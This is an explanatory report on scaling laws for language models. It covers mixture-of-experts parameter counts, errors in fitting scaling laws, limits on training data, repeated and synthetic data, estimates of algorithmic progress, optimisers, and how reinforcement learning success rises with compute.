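The formula has a single parameter count, N, but a mixture-of-experts model has two that matter. The active parameters, which are those used for a given token, account for most of the compute. The total also affects the loss, because the extra blocks, or experts, add capacity with almost no extra arithmetic. Constants fitted to dense models, in which every token uses every parameter, therefore don't carry over to mixture-of-experts models.

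Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained more than 670 mixture-of-experts models with budgets of 10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOP. They tracked FLOP per token, active parameters (the weights a chip has to read for each token) and total parameters (the weights it has to store) separately. In their main search, the total was 12 to 30 times the active count. Three of their designs needed nearly the same FLOP per token but had totals ranging from 5.3 billion to 10.0 billion parameters, so a developer who compares designs only by compute may miss a nearly twofold difference in memory.

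They also count compute exactly instead of using 6ND. The designs in the search took 7 to 17 FLOP per active parameter for each training token, so 6ND would have counted only 35% to 86% of the work. Most of the difference comes from attention over passages of 8,192 tokens. Attention should matter less in frontier models, which have much wider layers.

In their fit, the best number of tokens grows as C^0.456 and the best FLOP per token as C^0.544, again close to an equal split. At 5×10^26 FLOP this gives about 35 trillion tokens, almost the same as the 36 trillion in the refit of Chinchilla. The match may be a coincidence, since the budget is more than a million times larger than any of their runs and the data were different. Wan and colleagues also found that the range of near-optimal designs widens as compute grows, so developers of large models have more freedom to suit the design to their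 hardware.

### How a fit can mislead

A moderate error in the recommended split raises the loss only slightly, because the loss is nearly flat around the optimum. Czech and colleagues found a bias in Hoffmann's fixed-budget method, which many AI laboratories have used. The method fits a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size, but the true curve is not a parabola, so when α and β differ, the fitted minimum lies slightly to one side of the true one. This error occurs even with noise-free data and grows as the range of tested model sizes widens. With Chinchilla's constants, the recommended size is off by 0.3% when the tested sizes run from half to twice the optimum, and by 4.1% when they run from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum.

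Real experiments add larger errors when the tested sizes are not centred on the best one. Czech and colleagues read the Llama 3 data off Meta's graph and found that the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than fitting the loss formula directly. Assuming the direct fit is correct, they estimate that following the parabola would waste 6.5% of the training budget for Llama 3.1 405B, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

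Errors in the predicted loss matter more, because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. In the refit above, lowering the loss by 0.016 takes ten times the compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of runs, including those for Chinchilla and Llama 3, and fitted the five constants in the usual way, which is to start from many guesses, adjust the constants from each one to reduce the error, and keep the best result. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

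Some of that spread came from poor fitting, because the usual procedure left errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better fitting doesn't always solve the problem. In an artificial example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still gave forecasts that differed 75-fold. These factors are extremes, and they don't show how likely a forecast is to be that far out. They are still a good reason to distrust a single curve, and Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the range of predictions from all near-optimal fits.

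The formula may also be wrong. Chinchilla's version adds separate terms for model size and data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Kaplan's version links the two terms. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with a link like Kaplan's. When fitted to one full set of runs, the Skaling and Chinchilla formulas both account for more than 99% of the variation in loss, but Chinchilla's error on models larger than those fitted is about three times Skaling's. On the most distant runs, the two do about equally well. When the fit uses a sparser, L-shaped selection of runs, Chinchilla's error at that distance is about six times Skaling's. A close fit to small runs is therefore weak evidence for a formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a similar problem in Hoffmann's own data. Chinchilla's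 formula predicted larger runs poorly, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

### Whether small experiments predict large runs

Poorly tuned runs can hide a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. At each size, they tried different combinations of hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) and kept the best results. With four combinations per size, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated weakly. It predicted the larger model's performance accurately only with 256.

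Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who gives every size the same light tuning will therefore make the small models look worse than they are and fit a line with the wrong slope. This agrees with what Porian and colleagues found about Kaplan's runs. Lourie and colleagues differ from them in finding that the way of counting parameters made little difference to the quality of the fit. The two results are compatible, because a law can predict the loss well and still give a biased exponent for the best model size.

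Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments are useful for comparing designs, such as different placements of a particular kind of layer, but that small errors compound when a developer extrapolates the loss. Their largest test model was only about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit, and GPT-3 is about 650 times larger than that test model. The study therefore supports careful extrapolation over short distances. Developers can reduce the risk by adding medium-sized runs before committing to the largest one, though these runs use more compute.

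### From loss to useful ability

The formula predicts a language model's loss, but people care about its performance on tasks, and the formula does not convert one into the other. Even a 1% fall in loss can matter, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. With the refit constants, the predicted loss is 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions on 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Other differences may have contributed to this gain, because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser and the mix of data.

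The gain also varied by subject. Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 subjects, equally well on two and worse on four, including college mathematics. Gains on other tasks are even less predictable. Lourie and colleagues found in earlier work that as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. With scale, models improve suddenly on some tasks, and on others they get worse before getting better, or only get worse.

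Predicting ability from loss instead of directly from compute removes part of this difficulty. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss had about the same abilities, even when they differed in size, design or training settings. Keeping the data the same is hard in practice, since developers often change it between model generations. The formula also covers only pretraining, so it cannot predict what a later stage of RL will add.

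## Checking whether there is enough data

A forecast of larger training runs is also a forecast of larger datasets. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C/6)

A run with 100 times the compute therefore needs ten times the tokens.

### How much text exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the supply of public human text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised the estimate in 2024. They calculated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages by comparing the number of results Google reported for each of 100 words with that word's known frequency in clean web text. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Together, these middle values give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each value, they got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

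Much of this text is too poor to train on. One estimate, based on two studies of filtering, is that developers can use 10–40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. If 20% is usable, the indexed web holds about 100 trillion good tokens. The next table compares that figure with the data needed for three training runs. The last two columns assume fivefold overtraining, or 100 tokens per parameter, which takes √5 times as much data for the same compute.

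| Training compute | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Passes over 100 trillion tokens | Tokens at 100 per parameter | Passes over 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 41 trillion | 0.4 | 91 trillion | 0.9 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 183 trillion | 1.8 | 408 trillion | 4.1 |
| 2×10^29 FLOP | 816 trillion | 8.2 | 1,826 trillion | 18 |

The refit of the Chinchilla constants gives slightly lower requirements of 36, 155 and 667 trillion tokens, and using some of the compute for RL instead of pretraining lowers them further. A run the size of Grok 4 therefore has ample data, a run of 10^28 FLOP has to train on most of the good text twice, and a run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs a large amount of repetition or another source of data.

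Villalobos and colleagues count repeated passes as extra data, which raises the effective stock to about 400 trillion tokens. They expect the stock of web text to grow by 0–10% a year. Training datasets had been growing 2.4× a year and stood at around 10 trillion tokens for the largest models of 2024. On these trends, datasets would reach the size of the effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, at a training run of about 5×10^28 FLOP. With fivefold overtraining, this would happen a year earlier, at about 6×10^27 FLOP. Training compute growing 5× a year from Grok 4's level would also reach 5×10^28 FLOP in the middle of 2028. This agreement only weakly supports the date, because both calculations extrapolate growth from the same period.

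The date when training text is expected to run out has changed before. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites the first edition of the forecast for the estimate that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. By the time the forecast was revised, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could make a better dataset than hand-picked sources, which meant that far more text counted as high-quality. The estimate of how much text is available depends at least as much on filtering as on the size of the web.

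Growth could continue after that date, because a developer can keep the data fixed and put more compute into a larger model. Villalobos and colleagues applied the refit constants to a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens. They found that larger models could deliver gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute, but would need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to do so. Progress would continue for another three to six years, but at a slowing rate. The calculation leaves out overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text that don't help it predict new text.

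### What a repeated token is worth

An epoch is one pass through the dataset. To measure the value of further epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to about 9 billion parameters on samples of C4, a collection of web text. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each processed 178 billion tokens. One trained for one epoch on 178 billion different tokens, and the other trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

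They summarised their results by replacing D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. With this value, four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.5, and more repetition can never raise the total above 16. Villalobos and colleagues based their allowance for repetition on this work but limited it to a factor of five, because reaching higher values would make training very inefficient.

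The formula wrongly implies that another pass over the data never does harm. In some runs, including ones with 44 epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through, and their formula predicted far too low a loss. They expected that regularisation, a set of methods for limiting overfitting, could prevent the rise.

### Getting more from a fixed dataset

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested that idea by studying how low the loss can go when data are fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and the lowest it reached was about 3.75.

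The first improvement was much stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With stronger weight decay, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43.

The second was an ensemble, a group of models trained separately from different random starts, with their predictions averaged. Three models of 300 million parameters did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The fitted curves level off at 3.17 as the number and size of the models grow without limit. Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match this. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched what ordinary training would achieve with 3.75 times as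 much data.

Serving an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but distilling it into one model avoids most of that. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text together, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model.

These gains take far more compute than a frontier developer can use per token. By the 6ND rule, the ensemble of five takes about 11,000 times as much compute as a Chinchilla-optimal run on the same 200 million tokens, and even one of the smallest regularised models takes 240 times as much. A Chinchilla-optimal run on 100 trillion tokens takes 3×10^27 FLOP, so a run of 2×10^29 FLOP uses only 67 times as much. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fits suggest that the advantage persists with more data, but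 a forecaster should not assume that runs in 2030 will need only a fifth as much data.

Continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on specialised text, is closer to practical use. An ensemble of eight 3-billion-parameter Llama models, trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on 73 billion tokens. Tuning explains part of the apparent 17.5-fold reduction in data. The 73-billion-token run used an earlier study's settings, and a smaller batch size alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

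### Scaling laws that include overfitting

Two scaling laws from May 2026 add overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty for repetition:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1+R))^β + P R^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the number of unique tokens rises. With no repeats, the formula reduces to Chinchilla's. Lovelace and colleagues fitted it to models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes in the runs that repeated data. They found δ = 1.675, so each further pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

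The next table applies their constants to a model of 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens. The floor and the term for model size add up to 2.49 in every row.

| Passes | Loss from limited data | Overfitting penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 |

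Eight epochs are best here, and training for 16 doubles the compute and makes the model worse. For a model four times as large, three or four epochs are best. Past a certain compute budget, a developer with fixed data should therefore train a larger model for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice with 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 FLOP, using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Training 2.2 billion parameters for three epochs, as their law recommends, gave a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the 950 million parameters and seven epochs recommended by Muennighoff's law.

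Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, using smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace this to Chinchilla constants that came from Hoffmann's runs and explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff's single-epoch results. With refitted constants, the advice reverses. One result still favours the older advice. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained two models on 25 billion unique tokens with 9.3×10^21 FLOP each, the one with 27% fewer parameters did better than the one sized by Chinchilla's law.

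Strong weight decay cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70%, which supports Kim's finding, but it raised the loss when every token was new. It began to help overall once compute reached 130 to 170 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for the dataset. If the same threshold applied at frontier scale, a run of 2×10^29 FLOP on 100 trillion tokens would use too little compute for strong weight decay to help.

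Nobody has tested whether the ratio holds, and we can't determine that from the law itself. Lovelace and colleagues also give a simpler version with one free constant in the penalty instead of four. The simpler version explains 98.5% of the variation in their runs, and the fuller one explains 99.7%. But for a run of 10^28 FLOP with two passes over 100 trillion tokens, the simpler version predicts a penalty of about 0.002 and the fuller one about 0.08. The first penalty is small even compared with the reducible loss at that scale, while the second is larger than the rest of the reducible loss combined. These experiments show that too much repetition does harm, but not how many passes a frontier model can make before it does.

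Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, make the overfitting term independent of the number of passes, because they measure the lowest loss reached at any point in training. A developer can keep that version of the model and discard the later ones. In the notation used here, with D as the total number of tokens processed, their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E) h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ

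L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so the predicted loss stays between E and L₀. For any fixed amount of unique data, there is a best model size, and a larger model cannot reach the same loss even with unlimited compute. The law predicted held-out runs better than five older formulas in 16 of 18 tests, including two on Muennighoff's data.

All of this concerns pretraining. Fine-tuning, when developers later adapt a model using fewer examples, can tolerate more repetition. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, with the same compute, several passes over a small set of long worked solutions can work better than one pass over a larger set.

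### Code, images, video and private text

Other kinds of data can supplement text. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into English text in ten proportions and found that adding code could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests of natural language. But frontier developers already train on a lot of code, so the trend includes much of this gain.

For images and video, Villalobos and colleagues convert each picture to about 30 text tokens, a midpoint between one estimate of three and the several hundred that image models typically use. This gives roughly 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. The video figure is very rough. Users upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube a year. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads come to nearly 300 trillion tokens, about three times the 100 trillion in the paper's calculation, so the video total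 should also be about three times as large. But if the useful part of a video is mostly the speech, each second is worth at most five tokens, and the total falls at least sixfold.

Even the larger figure would not delay a shortage for long, because a need that grows 2.4× a year rises tenfold in under three years. It is also unclear how far a token of video can replace a token of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that training on an even mix of text and some other kinds of data improves what a model learns from each. They do not estimate how many tokens of other data would replace one token of text. Genomics and astronomy produce about a thousand times as much data as the web's text, images and video, but their data are highly repetitive and noisy.

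Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and that using all of it would delay running out of data by about a year and a half. Training on it would seriously violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also probably of lower quality, and rival companies hold it, so no single developer could train on all of it.

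Paying people to write is even slower. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Synthetic text

Synthetic text, meaning text that models generate, is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is unclear whether training on such text adds anything.

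The clearest experiment in its favour is a second one by Kim and colleagues. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The second model clearly beat the first and matched the predicted limit for a single regularised model of any size. The generated text cannot have contained facts that were absent from the original data, so the gain came from using the same data more fully. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that this procedure works like an ensemble of the two models.

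The main evidence against synthetic text is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a simple case in which a bell curve is fitted to some data, a new curve is fitted to samples drawn from the first, and the process repeats. The spread shrinks towards zero because a finite sample tends to miss rare values, and the next curve cannot recover them. If each generation uses the standard fit to 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, reaching 37% of the original after 100 generations. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and typically appears within a few generations when each round has too little fresh real data.

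A small amount of real data may not be enough to prevent model collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) trained diffusion models, the type behind most image generators, on a mix of fresh and generated samples in each round. With 10% fresh data, the generated samples drifted further from the true distribution each round. Researchers disagree about whether adding synthetic data to all the earlier real data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites studies in which the error levelled off, and others in which this approach only delayed collapse or mixing in real data failed to prevent it.

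The disagreement is partly about which baseline to use. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text can meet that definition even if it is better than one trained on the real text alone. A developer who has run out of natural text only needs to know whether the mixture improves on the real text alone, and in Kim's experiment it did.

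Synthetic data therefore work best when the developer keeps the real data in the mix and goes through few generations. They also help where a program can check the output, because checking removes errors that would otherwise pass to the next model. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. Ordinary prose is much harder to check. Unlabelled machine text on the web is risky because a developer who scrapes it can't control its share of the training data. Changes to training can help somewhat. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that ignoring tokens the model already predicts with high confidence let models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed.

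Synthetic text can probably extend the supply of training data, and it can help more in mathematics and programming. The evidence doesn't support counting each generated token as a new one.

### How to tell whether data have become the limit

A developer can test whether data are the limit by changing the same run in two ways. The first change doubles the compute and keeps the unique data fixed, and the second doubles the compute in the same way but also doubles the unique data. If only the second lowers the loss appreciably, data are the limit. In the worked example from Lovelace's law, the model reaches a loss of 3.21 after eight passes over 200 million tokens. Doubling the compute by making 16 passes over those tokens raises the loss to 3.41, while using the doubled compute for eight passes over 400 million tokens lowers it to 3.00.

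Outsiders rarely see such experiments and must rely on less direct signs, most of which have other explanations. A pause in the growth of the largest runs could mean a shortage of text, but developers also choose smaller runs for other reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. A shortage should also raise spending on licensed text and expert writers relative to chips, but developers buy such data for its quality too. Developers commonly make several passes over a small, well-chosen part of the data, and this does not indicate a general shortage.

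The best figures for judging whether a developer is short of text are the number of tokens per active parameter and the number of passes over general web text. If text were short, the developer's largest model would have fewer tokens per active parameter than the one before, perhaps below 20, and would still go over most of its web text several times. A developer short of chips would instead train a smaller model on less data, and one that wanted cheaper inference would raise the tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, had about 39 tokens per parameter and did not fit the pattern of a text shortage. To check the leading closed models of 2026, a forecaster would need the developers to publish both figures.

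## Separating the gain from compute from the gain from better methods

A model from 2025 usually does better than a 2020 model trained with the same amount of compute, because developers have found better network designs, data and training procedures. A forecaster who credits these gains to compute will expect too much from the next tenfold increase in compute. The gains may still depend partly on growth in compute, however, so they could slow when that growth stops.

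### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure a better method by how much compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, its gain is 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the actual training compute multiplied by this gain. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP with a gain of 3 has an effective compute of 1.5×10^27 FLOP, which is what the old method would have needed for the same performance. "Methods" here includes better data as well as better algorithms.

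Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain for pretraining from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They compared the models' losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. To the Chinchilla formula they added the assumption that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year:

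N_eff = N e^(at)

D_eff = D e^(bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are fitted rates. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if actual compute stays the same. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months. Ho and colleagues found this 8.4-month doubling time, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. It corresponds to 2.7× a year, which later work rounds to 3×. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in actual compute contributed more to the improvement over the period than better methods did.

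The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. But some have better algorithms and data than others, and if those developers also use more compute, gains from better methods can be attributed to compute in the fit, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress about tenfold.

### Why the estimates run from 3× to 60× a year

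In a later study, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. No single test covers the whole period, because early models score close to zero on hard tests and recent ones score close to 100% on easy tests. Ho and colleagues therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

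where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and s is a slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Overlapping results link models that never took the same test. GPT-4 gets a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

They then separated compute from methods with a second equation:

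capability = k ln C + b

The constant k is the gain from compute when the method stays the same. It averaged 0.168 within three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models in each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The remainder, b, measures the quality of the method, and it rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Matching one year of that progress with compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

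This figure is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama generations give 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the whole range runs from 1× to 50×. The share of progress due to better methods is less sensitive. If compute grows 5× a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, while better methods add 0.30. Repeating the calculation for each Llama generation puts the methods' share between 45% and 67%. On this evidence, compute and methods have contributed roughly equally to recent progress.

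In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls after someone has built that model. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. On the median line, required compute falls 16× a year. The mean, weighted by how much he trusted each line, is 57× a year.

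| Source | What it measures | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss after pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier capability on benchmarks | 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with an existing score | 16× or 57×, depending on the average |
| Epoch AI | The author's best guess for all training | 10× (2–50×) |

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a developer can distil the model it wants to match, by training on its outputs, and already knows the goal is achievable. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT but took 3% as much compute to train. The 6× estimate excludes distilled models, while Scher's includes them. Scher's data also cover post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

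Part of the difference is noise. The individual lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from 2× to about 30,000× a year, and some rest on very few models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. A gain of that size every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and that reasoning models use less training compute partly by using more at inference, but he accepted that 3× was too low for catch-up. He forecast that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about 13× in the year to September 2026, close to Scher's expectation of 20× (80% interval 2× to 200×).

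A figure between 3× and 10× suits a forecast of frontier models better than the catch-up rate does. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists two other figures near the bottom of that range: a guess of 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 3× based on the falling price of using open models.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

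All these estimates assume that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing parts of a small transformer with older versions and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made a difference of less than 2×. Going from an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by 7.9× in total. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×, so combining the published gains of individual inventions in this way overstates their total effect.

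The gap between the two designs grew with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times at 2.5. Its loss followed a steeper power law. Suppose the old design's reducible loss falls as C^−p and the new one's as C^−q, with q larger than p. To match a run of the new design, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(q/p), so the gain from switching is

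gain ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

With p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, every tenfold increase in compute makes the same invention worth 1.8 times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360× since the LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributed 352×, and the change from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of compute contributed another 3.7×. Together these make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, all the progress since 2012 might amount to only about 20×.

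The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose developers keep training the same modern transformer but increase the compute 4.1× a year. Its efficiency appears to improve 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an earlier transformer. Some of the 3× a year in the 2024 study may come from this effect, and that part would disappear if compute stopped growing.

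The experiments used models of only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have published little on how to scale them. Even the extrapolated total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× implied by the 2024 estimate. The evidence that some methods depend on scale is good, but the 88% figure is much less certain. It also covers only inventions up to 2023, so it doesn't show how much the gains from RL depend on scale.

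### How much of the progress is better data

Better data may explain some of the rest. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have gained more from improving their data than from changing their models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining one public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with one public dataset from each year. Recipes include the network design, the optimiser and the training settings. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

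Their figures for both changes together correspond to a gain of about 15×, while multiplying the two separate gains would give 44×. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall. The result also depends on the test, a set of fairly easy questions in English. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes code and scientific papers, did worse on these questions than models trained on older web text.

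Patel and Han think work on models still mattered, mainly because it made larger runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A comparison at 10^19 FLOP doesn't measure this benefit because the old recipes still work at that size. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text and aggressive filtering would force it to repeat its data.

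### What a better optimiser is worth

The optimiser carries out gradient descent itself. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for every parameter, so a rate low enough for the steepest slopes barely moves the parameters with shallow ones. Adam, the standard method for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient (m) and one of the square of its gradient (v). Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

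θ ← θ − η m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one parameter's gradient stays at 10 and another's stays at 0.001, both move by about η, because each gradient is divided by its own typical size. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m averages out to nearly zero while v doesn't, so the parameter moves little. The cost is two extra stored numbers per parameter. AdamW is a variant that applies weight decay separately from this update.

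Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts a whole weight matrix at a time. Any matrix of updates is a sum of separate patterns of change, each with its own strength, and a few strong patterns often dominate. Muon keeps the patterns but makes their strengths roughly equal, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 all become about 1. It needs a few more matrix multiplications than AdamW but stores one running average instead of two. In August 2025 Millidge wrote that Muon was starting to displace AdamW.

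Comparing optimisers fairly is difficult because each one needs its own settings. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of less than 2× for Adam over SGD that stayed about the same as their models grew. But they could hardly scale a transformer with SGD at batch sizes above 128, and they cite a 2025 study that found only a very small gap between the two optimisers once SGD had the right settings. A speed-up claimed for Muon is equally uncertain unless the researchers tuned AdamW as carefully as Muon.

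An optimiser that halved the compute needed for every training run would matter to a developer paying for a large run. But it would add only a one-time gain to the long-term trend, equal to about five months of growth in compute at 5× a year.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Pretraining loss follows a power law over a wide range, but success in reinforcement learning has an upper limit, because a model can't solve more than 100% of its problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the success rate rises with compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In the basic set-up, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems before an update. Every 100 steps, they measured the average success rate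 on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and they fitted it with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, the model has made 50% of the gain at C_mid, 90% at three times that compute and 99% at ten times, after which more training on the same problems achieves almost nothing.

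Calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because small rounding differences between the program that generates the attempts and the one that trains on them had been distorting the updates. A different loss function also raised the ceiling substantially. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached it. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and larger batches had a similar effect.

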